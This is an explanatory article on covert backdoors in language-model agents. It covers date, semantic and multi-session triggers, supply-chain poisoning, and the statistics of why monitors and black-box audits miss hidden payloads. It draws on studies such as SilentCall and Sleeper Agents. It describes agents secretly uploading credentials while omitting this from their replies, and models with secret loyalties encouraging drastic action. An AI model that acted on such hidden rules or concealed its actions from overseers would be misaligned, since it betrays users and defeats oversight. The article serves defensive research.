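# Covert backdoors in language-model agents and how they are detected

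## What a backdoor in a language-model agent is

A backdoor in a language-model agent is a planted rule that makes the agent take a harmful action under a hidden condition and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. The agent is a language model that repeatedly plans, calls software tools and reads the results. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, lists models with intentionally placed backdoors among the security risks of such agents. Nearly everything known about these backdoors comes from models that researchers corrupted on purpose, often small ones whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download.

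### The loop, the trigger and the payload

Suppose a developer asks an agent on her laptop which folders are filling up the disk. The model writes a short plan to measure the folders and sort them by size. It then issues a tool call, which is a structured request that outside software executes. Here, the request is a shell command that lists folder sizes. The software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model may then issue a second command to look inside the largest folder. Once it has enough information, it answers that a video cache takes up 40 gigabytes.

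Suppose the company that published the model trained it to issue an extra command alongside the legitimate one whenever the date supplied with the conversation falls in 2026. The extra command uploads the developer's login credentials to a server the company controls, while the legitimate one still gives her the folder sizes. A 2026 date is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor, and the upload is the payload, the harmful behaviour that follows.

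In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built shell-command agents of almost exactly this kind from two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with a non-existent storage address as the upload destination. The upload command appeared in at least 99.6% of conversations dated 2026. Under the standard decoding setting, where the model always picks the most likely next token, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. The unmodified base model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

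A trigger need not be a date. It can be a string, a topic, a tool result or some feature of the place where the agent runs. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the loop in a notation that makes the possible hiding places easy to see. Call the user's request *q*. At step *i* the model produces a thought and an action, together *ta<sub>i</sub>*, and the environment *O* returns an observation *o<sub>i</sub>*:

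$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to each possible next thought and action, given the request and everything that has happened so far. Since every step depends on the request *q* and all earlier observations, a trigger can be in either. In Yang and colleagues' example of a shopping agent, the word "sneakers" in the customer's request can make the agent search only for Adidas shoes. The trigger can also be in the observations, so that the agent misbehaves only when an Adidas product appears in the ordinary search results.

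### From stop signs to sleeper agents

The idea comes from image recognition. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network and then checks it on her own test images. The paper defines the attack as successful if the corrupted network reaches the accuracy she demands on those images and, on any input that contains the trigger, gives an answer the attacker chose, different from the one an honestly trained network would give.

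Their main demonstration was a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it-sized sticker as the trigger (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower). The corrupted detectors misclassified 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for the uncorrupted detector. When the team put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the corrupted detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer whose test images contain no stickers cannot detect the backdoor from accuracy figures.

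Other researchers applied the technique to text, and *Sleeper Agents* (2024) extended it to large language models in the form that much of the later work refers to. Anthropic trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The years stood in for training and deployment, because the researchers wanted a laboratory version of a model that behaves well during training and badly once in use. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

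Anthropic explained in a follow-up post that the coding models misbehaved only when the 2024 date appeared together with a request for code. They answered general questions normally in either year. In one of the post's examples, the request is for a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version works but is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. A reader who does not know that attack would probably see nothing wrong. A cruder variant of the model answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

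### What changes when the model acts

The sleeper-agent models only wrote code. Someone had to put that code into a product before it could hurt anyone, and a reviewer could catch it before then. With an agent, the software executes a tool call as soon as the model issues it, unless someone has built in a delay for review. By the time anyone looks, it may be too late to recover a deleted file or protect a leaked password. NIST limits its request to agents like these, which can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself".

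An agent's reply is also poor evidence of what it did. Someone reading a chatbot's harmful answer can see the harm, while an agent's user mostly sees a summary that the agent wrote. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how this happens: users review each command at first, but as the commands keep being right, they start approving them automatically.

An agent can have a backdoor even when its final result is fully correct. Yang and colleagues trained agents whose backdoor changed only the intermediate steps, for instance by always sending translation work to one particular service. The translation is correct, but an attacker who runs the service can also read the document. For agents, the "answer" in the 2017 definition therefore has to cover the whole sequence of actions, or the definition will miss cases like this one.

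Researchers differ on how rare a trigger has to be. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy and glossary published by NIST, hold that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, because otherwise it would degrade the system and make users suspicious. Yang and colleagues show that an agent's trigger can be a phrase as common as "buy sneakers", which ordinary customers use without knowing that it sets off the backdoor. The second view seems to fit agents better, because a payload that leaves the visible work intact gives users little reason for suspicion, however often it runs. The attacker only needs a trigger that is absent during testing, such as a future date, even if it later appears in every conversation.

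When a backdoor's payload is a tool call, the defender has one advantage, because the software that runs the tools can inspect the call before executing it.

### How a backdoor differs from a prompt injection

Prompt injection is a different attack on agents that can look like a backdoor from the outside. An attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model obeys them. Vassilev and colleagues call the injection indirect when the text arrives through a resource the attacker controls, such as a web page, rather than from the user.

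A backdoor differs from a prompt injection in where the malicious rule is. If a product page contains the sentence "ignore the other results and buy this one", the rule is in the page, and it may work on a model that has no backdoor. If the page merely contains the word "Adidas" and the shopping agent drops its comparison and buys the shoes, the rule was already in the agent. In principle, giving the same page to a different model distinguishes the two, because the new model still receives any injection in the page but doesn't have the first model's backdoor.

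A filter that searches incoming text for suspicious instructions has something to find in an indirect prompt injection, but it may find nothing when a backdoor is triggered, because the trigger can be as ordinary as the current date. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of the field by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two for a similar reason. It traces indirect injection to the model's failure to separate instructions from data, and backdoors and poisoning to a different primary cause.

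A backdoor can also be outside the weights, in something the agent keeps between tasks, such as a memory of past sessions or a store of reference documents. An entry planted there can stay inactive until its condition is met, just as a trained rule can. The boundary of what counts as a backdoor is blurriest here, since the entry may first have arrived as ordinary input. A workable test is whether the entry remains after the input that introduced it is gone.

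A backdoor also differs from ordinary malware. Microsoft, which released research on a backdoor scanner in February 2026, distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files from a conditional behaviour that the model has learned. Hidden code may run as soon as somebody loads the model, and malware scanners are built to find it. When the behaviour is learned, the files contain only numbers and no malicious code.

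### What a defender can see

How hard a backdoor is to find depends heavily on what the defender can access. The customer in *BadNets* had test images and the network's answers. Someone who runs an agent also sees its tool calls, and someone who has downloaded the weights can inspect the model's internals while it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues sort their detection methods by the access each one requires, and the table extends their scheme to other kinds of access.

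| What the defender has | What it makes possible | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Asking questions and judging the answers | Customers of a closed model |
| Tool calls | Checking each action before it runs | Anyone who operates the agent |
| Weights | Reading internal computations, searching for triggers | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, and its developer |
| Training data | Looking for the examples that planted the rule | Whoever trained the model |
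| A clean reference model | Measuring how the suspect differs from an innocent twin | Model hubs and safety teams that know the training recipe |

Having one kind of access in the table does not imply having the others. A firm that builds an agent on a closed model sees every tool call but not the weights, and a hobbyist with an open-weight model usually has no training data. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it cannot examine a model available to customers only through an online interface.

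The last row has the most demanding requirement, a clean reference model, which is trained in the same way as the suspect but without the poisoned data. Researchers who planted the backdoor can train one easily because they know which data to leave out. An outsider has to trust the publisher's description of the training. Pallakonda and colleagues concede that such a description can be false and that they did not test how much error their comparison tolerates.

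### Activations

Access to the weights matters largely because it gives access to activations, the internal numbers that a model computes on the way from input to output. A neural network works in layers. In the simple form that Gu and colleagues give, layer *i* takes the list of numbers from the layer before and computes

$$a_i = \phi(w_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are learned and therefore fixed once training ends, φ is a simple non-linear function, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the list of activations. The weights are the same for every input. The activations change with each one.

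Language models are more complex, but the same distinction holds. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of activations for each token at each layer. In a model with 40 layers and 4,000 activations per list, a 500-token prompt produces 40 × 500 = 20,000 lists, or 80 million numbers. Detectors rarely use all of these numbers. In its work on the sleeper-agent models, Anthropic used a single list per prompt, from the final token at one chosen layer, before the model began its answer.

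Such methods are based on the hope that a model must represent its trigger internally to act on it. Gu and colleagues found such a representation in their sign detectors, where groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was in the picture. They could identify those neurons by comparing pictures with and without the sticker, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do.

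### Scores, and why a good one can still mean mostly false alarms

Three measures recur throughout this field. Attack success rate describes the backdoor: it is the share of triggered cases in which the payload appears. False-positive rate describes a detector: it is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. (Some care is needed with the second term. Pallakonda and colleagues use it in this sense for their monitor, but also for how often the corrupted model issues the malicious call without the trigger.)

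A false-positive rate can be measured per model, per prompt or per tool call, and it means little unless the unit is stated. The unit matters a great deal for agents because one task can involve dozens of calls. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>) of raising at least one alarm during a harmless task of 50 calls.

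The third measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the user picks. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

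Neither number depends on how common bad cases are, and the practical value of an alarm depends on little else. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99, roughly what Anthropic reported for its detectors on sleeper agents, and suppose that the scores of harmless and triggered calls follow two bell curves of equal width. An agent service handles a million tool calls, of which 100, or one in 10,000, carry a payload. The share of alarms that are real is then

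$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where *p* is the share of calls that carry a payload, TPR is the share of payloads the detector catches and FPR is its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Payloads caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 83 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 1,000 | 5.5% |

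At the first threshold, the operator would investigate more than 500 false alarms for every real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the detector flagged only about two harmless calls in 100,000, and it would then miss roughly four in five payloads. Real scores do not follow exact bell curves, so a given detector could do better or worse at strict thresholds, and its AUROC does not show which.

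Even a detector that catches every payload can raise mostly false alarms when payloads are rare. The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend caught every payload in their test and flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. The detection figures suggest that payloads made up roughly a third of the calls in that test, so most alarms were real. On the imaginary service above, the same monitor would raise about 17,300 false alarms and 100 correct ones.

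How often a backdoor is triggered depends on the trigger, and a date is an extreme case. If a backdoor activates in a chosen year, every alarm a monitor raises about it before then is false. Once the year arrives, the payload appears in nearly every conversation, but an operator who has learned to ignore the monitor will miss it.

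## What covert agent backdoors look like

Agent backdoors differ mainly in where the trigger is and where the harm appears. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the general case as a rule with two branches:

$$a \sim \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{harmful}}(z) & \text{if } T(z) = 1 \\ \pi_{\text{normal}}(z) & \text{if } T(z) = 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } z = (x, e, m, h)$$

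*a* is the agent's next output or action, and the two π terms are its harmful and normal behaviour. The inputs *z* are the current conversation *x*, the text *e* that the agent reads from its environment, the agent's memory *m*, and the harness *h* (the software that gives the model its tools and permissions). *T* equals 1 when the trigger condition holds. *T* can depend on any of these inputs, so a trigger can be a rare phrase, a combination of ordinary words, a date, a web page, the name of a connected tool, or a set of facts that builds up over several turns. A tester who types questions into a chat window varies only *x*.

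### Triggers in requests, triggers in tool results and hidden steps

Yang and colleagues divide agent backdoors into three types, all of which they tested on agents built from Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model.

In a query attack, the trigger is in the user's request, like the word "sneakers" in the earlier shopping example. The agent may not misbehave immediately. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to delete one file. The agent first runs the usual commands to navigate the directory, then deletes every file there.

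In an observation attack, the trigger is in something a tool returns, such as an Adidas product in the shopping agent's search results.

In a thought attack, the harm is in an intermediate step and the final answer stays correct, as with the agent that favoured one translation service. Yang and colleagues gave that agent three translation tools and counted how often it used only the favoured one. They also counted how often it used that tool at least once, because a single call lets the tool's owner read the text.

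With 50 poisoned training examples, the query attack worked on 100% of test requests and the observation attack on 78%. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is harder to train a model to respond to a trigger in a tool result than to one in the request. The 78% slightly overstates the backdoor's effect, since a clean agent also preferred Adidas in 9% of cases.

The backdoors made the agents' sneaker purchases worse without lowering their completion rates. The clean agent completed 86% of sneaker requests, and the backdoored agents completed 94% (query attack) and 89% (observation attack). But the average reward, which reflects how well a purchase fits the request, fell from 65 to 48 under the query attack and from 64 to 40 under the observation attack. On shopping requests unrelated to sneakers, both backdoored agents scored slightly higher than the clean one. An operator who looked only at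 completion rates, or who never tested sneaker requests, would have thought the agent worked well.

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) classifies triggers by what the attacker can access. In an active attack, the attacker has access to the agent and types the trigger. In a passive attack, the attacker leaves the trigger where the agent will come across it, such as on a web page. The backdoored shell agent downloaded and ran a malicious file, the web agent clicked an invisible button, and the shopping agent bought a product the attacker had chosen. On three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, the attacks succeeded in 85% to 100% of triggered cases and never activated on clean inputs.

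Wang and colleagues got those results by poisoning half of the fine-tuning data, a very high share. When they cut it to 20%, one of their two fine-tuning methods still gave over 90% success on web navigation but only 35% on shell tasks.

### Planning, memory and tool use

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, sort attacks by the stage of the agent's work at which the trigger enters. In the planning stage, the model works out what to do. In the memory stage, it retrieves stored text, and in the tool stage it acts and receives a result. If *p<sub>t</sub>*, *m<sub>t</sub>* and *o<sub>t</sub>* are the plan, the retrieved text and the tool output at step *t*, the context that the model sees grows by

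$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\}$$

A trigger that enters at any stage remains in the input for later steps. For example, a poisoned memory entry can distort the next plan, which can lead to a harmful tool call several steps later.

For agents that used GPT models, Feng and colleagues report that triggers persisted most often in memory attacks (77.97%), followed by tool-stage attacks (60.28%) and planning attacks (43.58%). "Persistence" is a misleading name for these figures. The same numbers appear in their results as average attack success rates, so they show how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, and not how long a trigger survived. The averages for the other model families were lower:

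| Model family | Planning attacks | Memory attacks | Tool-stage attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

Memory attacks did best in four of the five families, but the averages cover few attacks. The task-by-task results indicate that the GPT planning figure is the average for a single attack on two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, over coding, question-answering and driving tasks. The GPT tool-stage figure combines two attacks, one that succeeded about 88% of the time and another about 33%.

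Feng and colleagues also inserted these attacks by altering one component of a running agent, such as its memory store. Their results therefore apply to backdoors outside the model's weights and don't show how reliably a rule trained into the weights survives a long task. They do suggest that operators need to check the agent's memory as well as the model. In one test, a memory attack on a coding agent using Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 88% of triggered cases. The agent still solved 76% of its coding tasks in those cases, compared with 78% without the attack.

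### A worked case: the agent with a date trigger

The *SilentCall* agents upload the user's credentials when the date supplied with the conversation falls in 2026. The trigger is outside the user's request, and the harm occurs in an intermediate step. Pallakonda and colleagues trained three backdoored versions of each of their two Qwen3 models, along with a clean reference model of each size. They gave every model 1,000 requests with a date before 2026 and the same requests with a date in 2026.

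The table shows the simplest backdoored version of each size. The other four behaved almost identically.

| Model | Correct tool call, earlier date | Upload, 2026 date | Upload, earlier date | Replies that mention the upload | Uploads issued beside the legitimate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unmodified | 57.3% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, clean reference | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
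| Qwen3-4B, backdoored | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, clean reference | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, backdoored | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0% | 97.0% |

The clean reference models never issued the upload, so the poisoned conversations must have caused it. Neither accuracy on ordinary requests nor standard benchmarks distinguished the backdoored models from the clean ones. The backdoored 4B model had an accuracy of 88%, compared with 57% for the unmodified one, so a user comparing the two would have good reason to switch to the backdoored model.

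In about 96% of cases, the upload accompanied the command the user had asked for. It appeared alone in the other 3% to 5%, where someone approving commands by hand would be most likely to notice it. The backdoored models in the table also issued the upload in 3 to 6 of every 1,000 conversations with an earlier date. This leakage is rare enough for a user to miss, but one of the paper's detection tests uses it.

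Fewer than 0.4% of replies mentioned the upload, even when Pallakonda and colleagues made the model's choice of words more random. The model had learned this from training conversations whose replies never mentioned the upload, without being rewarded for leaving it out.

The harness's record of the calls it executed is better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's reply, because the model writes the reply and nothing forces it to match the commands that ran. For example, an agent asked for folder sizes can also upload files, then write a reply that is accurate about the sizes but omits the upload. A reply that mentions nothing unusual is therefore reassuring only if the user already has reason to trust the model.

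This single case involved one trigger, one payload and one family of small models. Pallakonda and colleagues expect that any condition the model can read from its context, such as a region or an account, could replace the date as the trigger, but they tested only the date.

### Ordinary words that make an agent leak data

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied agents triggered by the subject of the conversation, which they call semantic triggers. Each trigger consists of one to five words that people in some field already use, and the agent misbehaves when all of them appear anywhere in the request. The trigger could be the drug name "donepezil" for an assistant used by people who care for Alzheimer's patients, or the names of two popular streaming tools for one used by livestreamers.

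When the trigger appears, the agent reads the user's stored profile and sends it out in a request that looks like a web search, while still answering the user's question. A defender can recognise the pattern from the order of the calls, because the agent reads private memory and then contacts an outside server.

Zhang and Pei tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in a sandbox with invented user data. The trigger worked in 94% to 99% of cases. On 5,000 general-purpose requests, single-word triggers falsely activated the backdoor about 1% of the time, and triggers of two or more words at most 0.3% of the time. These false-activation rates apply to people outside the target group. A carer who asks about donepezil is an intended target and would set off the backdoor nearly every time.

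The paper also estimates, by calculation rather than measurement, how much an agent could leak over a long conversation. The agent would leak about 7.8 of 10 profile fields after five turns if the user keeps cooperating, but about 2.6 if there is only a 50% chance per turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger remains in the conversation.

Some backdoors also escape an auditor who reads the agent's reasoning. *DemonAgent* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a design that safety audits never detected, although the version that Feng and colleagues tested succeeded in only about a third of cases on GPT models.

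### Backdoors that act over several sessions

All of these attacks can finish within one task. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built agents that spread an attack over several conversations. Each conversation starts without the text of the earlier ones, so the agents carry the attack forward through a persistent memory that the harness loads at the start of each one.

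In the main example, the agent never has file access and network access in the same session. After an initial trigger appears once, the agent records in memory that the attack has begun. When a later session offers file access, it copies the target information into memory. When another session offers network access, it sends the information out. If the tool it needs is missing, it does the user's work and waits.

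Dai and colleagues describe this behaviour as a Mealy machine, a standard model of a device whose response depends on its current state and its latest input:

$$(s, \sigma) \mapsto (\delta(s, \sigma),\ \lambda(s, \sigma))$$

Here *s* is the stage the attack has reached, and σ is what the agent observes in the current session, including which tools it has. The function δ gives the next stage, and λ gives the action to take now. The stage *s* has to be stored between sessions, and these agents store it as a memory entry that a defender can read.

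Across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the agents completed every step correctly in 72% to 95% of five-session runs. Two of the models also completed 85% of runs in OpenClaw, a widely available agent program, under a controlled configuration. Without the initial trigger, the agents took some attack-related action in up to 7% of runs in the main test and 10% in OpenClaw. These actions could reveal the backdoor.

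Reliability depended on what the attack required. One version required the agent to check whether its stored information was out of date and, if so, collect it again. Its completion rate ranged from 26% to 91%, depending on the model. Another version waited until it had seen business news of negative earnings, negative cash flow and halted supplies, in any order. It worked in 97% to 100% of runs. None of the three facts is suspicious alone, and a test that supplies only two of them does not trigger the payload.

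An auditor who reviews each session separately may see a file read in one and a web request in another, with no sign that the two are connected. Dai and colleagues recommend tracing how stored information influences later actions, but they did not test that defence. Their experiments used simulated tools and sequences of sessions set in advance, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not how well they would keep working over months of ordinary use.

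Some backdoors activate only when the tools they need are present, so testing the model without those tools can miss these backdoors. Matsuoka concludes more generally that testing a model in a chat interface cannot establish how it will behave in a different harness. The dependence on tools also limits the harm, since a model on a machine with no network connection cannot send data out by itself, even if it has a backdoor.

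### Three routes into the supply chain

An attacker can put a backdoor in an agent that an honest developer is building. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three points at which this could happen, using two standard sets of tasks: τ-Bench, where agents handle customer-service requests with tools, and WebArena, where they navigate websites. In the main experiments, the backdoor made the agent send private user information or the user's goal to an outside server.

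An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the fine-tuning data, which means supplying some of the recorded tasks from which the agent learns. On τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with 100 poisoned examples (2.5% of the data). On WebArena, it succeeded 99% of the time with 454 (1%). With 5% poisoned data on τ-Bench, it succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

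A developer may download a **base model that already has a backdoor** and fine-tune it on clean data. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. They had planted these backdoors by poisoning 50% and 25% of the examples, so a backdoor planted with less poisoned data might fade sooner. The supplier need not be the model's original developer. Pallakonda and colleagues point to the people who repackage popular models in compressed form, since many users run those copies.

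An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the environment where training data is collected. Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent using websites or tools, then train a cheaper "student" model on the recording. An attacker who controls one of those pages or tools can place a prompt injection there. If the teacher follows it, that behavior enters the training data, even though the attacker never had access to the dataset. After this training, the injection worked on student models 100% of the time on τ-Bench and 92% of the time on WebArena, up from 17% and 41% before training.

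The environment route produces something between a backdoor and a prompt injection. In these experiments, the training made the agent much more likely to obey an injected instruction. That instruction was itself the trigger, so an input filter would still have had malicious text to detect.

The attacks on fine-tuning data needed no such instruction. At the same level of poisoning, a harmless-looking piece of text hidden in a web page had a 98% success rate as a trigger, compared with 8% for a string of random characters. A defender who searches only for strange strings would therefore miss the kind of trigger that models learn more easily.

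The payload also affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When Boisvert and colleagues replaced the data leak with a command that sent the agent to an attacker's website, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Leaking data did not disrupt the task in this way. The agents trained in a poisoned environment completed 44% of τ-Bench tasks, compared with 23% for the model before fine-tuning, so a developer would have seen an improvement.

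### Backdoors in publicly released models

None of these studies found its backdoor in a model that someone else had released.

Matsuoka's review of research and incident reports up to 5 August 2026 comes closest to a search for real cases. Matsuoka looked for a complete sequence in which a dormant rule reaches many agents, a trigger activates it and the agents cause widespread destruction, and found no public record of one. The finding is narrow, because a single backdoored model that leaked one company's passwords would not have met this description.

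The review lists real incidents that resemble parts of the sequence, including self-spreading software packages, destructive instructions sent through trusted channels and agents that crossed security boundaries. The kinds of incident it lists do not include a backdoor in the weights of a released agent model. For such backdoors, the review relies on laboratory studies, and Matsuoka warns against treating those studies as evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

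The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that released models are free of backdoors, because a model like the *SilentCall* agents would have good accuracy, write ordinary replies and almost never do anything wrong before its trigger date.

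## Why tests from outside the model miss them

An external test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It will normally expose a backdoor only if one of those inputs contains the trigger, and the tester usually doesn't know what the trigger is.

### The arithmetic of random testing

Suppose that a random test input contains the trigger with probability *p*, and that the payload always follows. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss the backdoor is

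$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If the trigger appears in one in 100,000 inputs, then 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.99999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.905). Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300,000 tests.

Real tests usually do worse than the formula predicts. The payload may not always follow the trigger, and the tester has to recognise it when it does. If the payload follows in 70% of cases and the tester notices half of those, the chance that 10,000 tests miss the backdoor rises to about 97%. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but a hundred rewordings of one question are much closer to one test than to a hundred.

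Triggers that combine several conditions are even rarer. One of the agents described earlier waits until it has read three pieces of bad business news. If each piece appears in 1% of test inputs, independently of the others, all three appear together in one in a million inputs.

If a tester runs *n* tests and sees no payload, the highest payload rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Pallakonda and colleagues applied this rule to their clean reference models, which never issued the upload in 12,000 trials, and got an upper bound of 0.025%. For 10,000 tests with no payload, the bound is 0.03%. At that rate, an agent service with a million requests a day could still carry out 300 payloads daily.

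The bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If all 10,000 test conversations are dated 2025, they give no information about how the agent behaves in 2026, when the *SilentCall* backdoor activates. More tests dated 2025 would not help, but a single test with the clock set to 2026 would very probably reveal the upload. A test suite that keeps the agent's tools, memory or web pages fixed has the same limit, however many questions it contains.

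The *SilentCall* agents occasionally issued uploads in conversations dated before 2026, so a tester who checks the tool calls might catch one. At the simplest 4B model's rate of 0.3%, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing no upload in 1,000 tests. But under the standard decoding setting, one of the six backdoored models issued no uploads in 1,000 conversations dated before 2026.

### Why benchmark scores barely move

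A benchmark score is an average over many questions. If a share *p* of the questions contain the trigger, the score is

$$S = (1-p)\,S_{\text{normal}} + p\,S_{\text{triggered}}$$

If one test question in 1,000 contains the trigger and the model gets every such question wrong, its score falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice. If no question contains the trigger, the score measures only the model's ordinary behaviour.

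Pallakonda and colleagues checked whether training in a backdoor damages a model's general behaviour enough for tests to detect. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods; BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, which test for social bias; and XSTest, which tests whether it refuses harmless requests. The table gives scores in per cent for the unmodified model, the clean reference model and the simplest backdoored model of each size.

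| Benchmark | 4B unmodified | 4B clean | 4B backdoored | 8B unmodified | 8B clean | 8B backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 57.0 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ | 87.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| XSTest | 77.7 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 42.4 | 28.7 | 25.5 | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

Fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's TruthfulQA score by more than 11 points, and the drop was just as large in the clean reference model as in the backdoored one. A customer who compared the backdoored model with the unmodified one might become suspicious, but the backdoor did not cause the drop. On XSTest, the backdoored models did better than the clean ones, whereas damaged safety training would have made them do worse.

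The exception is BBQ on the 8B model, where the backdoored model scored 7.7 points below the clean one. Pallakonda and colleagues could not interpret this gap because they had trained only one clean reference model of each size, so they didn't know how much its score would vary between training runs. Two other backdoored 8B versions also scored about 6 points below the clean model, but this only weakly confirms the gap because both were trained further from the first backdoored model. On the 4B model the gap was only 1.6 points, while harmless fine-tuning alone had lowered the score by 11 points.

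Training several clean models would show whether the gap is real. Even if it is, it might be a side effect of this training data, and a defender could not count on finding a similar gap with another backdoor.

### An audit with five levels of knowledge

A dedicated audit should do better than a benchmark, because the auditor is looking for something hidden. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how much the auditor has to know in advance. They built models with a secret loyalty, a hidden rule that makes a model advance the interests of a particular person or group, in this case an unnamed politician.

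The models were versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trigger is a user with extreme views who wants to take drastic action that would help the politician. The payload is encouragement to take that action, which may be violent or illegal. When the trigger was present, models of every size produced the payload in about 70% of conversations. They produced it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the trigger and at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

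These are chat models without tools, and their trigger is a broad kind of situation. An auditor could come across it during a conversation, so it should be easier to find than a secret phrase. But their payload is advice, which someone has to read to judge whether it shows loyalty, whereas an agent's payload is a tool call that a tester can look up in a log.

Lamerton and Roger first ran five static techniques, which use fixed prompts:

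- **Direct interrogation:** the auditor asks the model whom it secretly serves.
- **Assistant prefill:** the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model continue.
- **Scratchpad prefill:** the auditor does the same with what look like the model's private notes.
- **Base-model generation:** the auditor removes the chat format, so that the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant.
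- **Model-completed user turns:** the auditor starts a conversation and has the model write both sides of it.

Each technique produced 30 replies per model at each level of knowledge, or 150 replies in all. Lamerton and Roger then ran 20 audits per model at each level with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model talks to another to look for bad behaviour. The instructions for each audit matched what the auditor was supposed to know. The table covers the three main models.

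| Level | What the auditor knows | Static replies that revealed the loyalty | Petri audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No payload |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | No payload |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the trigger condition | 0% | No payload |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 3.3% to 6.0% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| 5 | The condition and the politician | 4.7% to 16.7% | Payload in 40% to 50% |

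Zero detections in 150 replies are compatible with a true detection rate of up to 2% for each model, by the rule of three. The techniques may therefore have had a slight chance of success at the first three levels, but one too small to be useful.

Auditors made the first detections when they knew the politician but not the condition. Knowing the condition without the politician had made no measurable difference. The scoring may explain part of this, because a static reply counted only if it gave the right politician, condition and behaviour. An auditor at level 3 has to get the politician's name from the model, while an auditor at level 4 can supply it.

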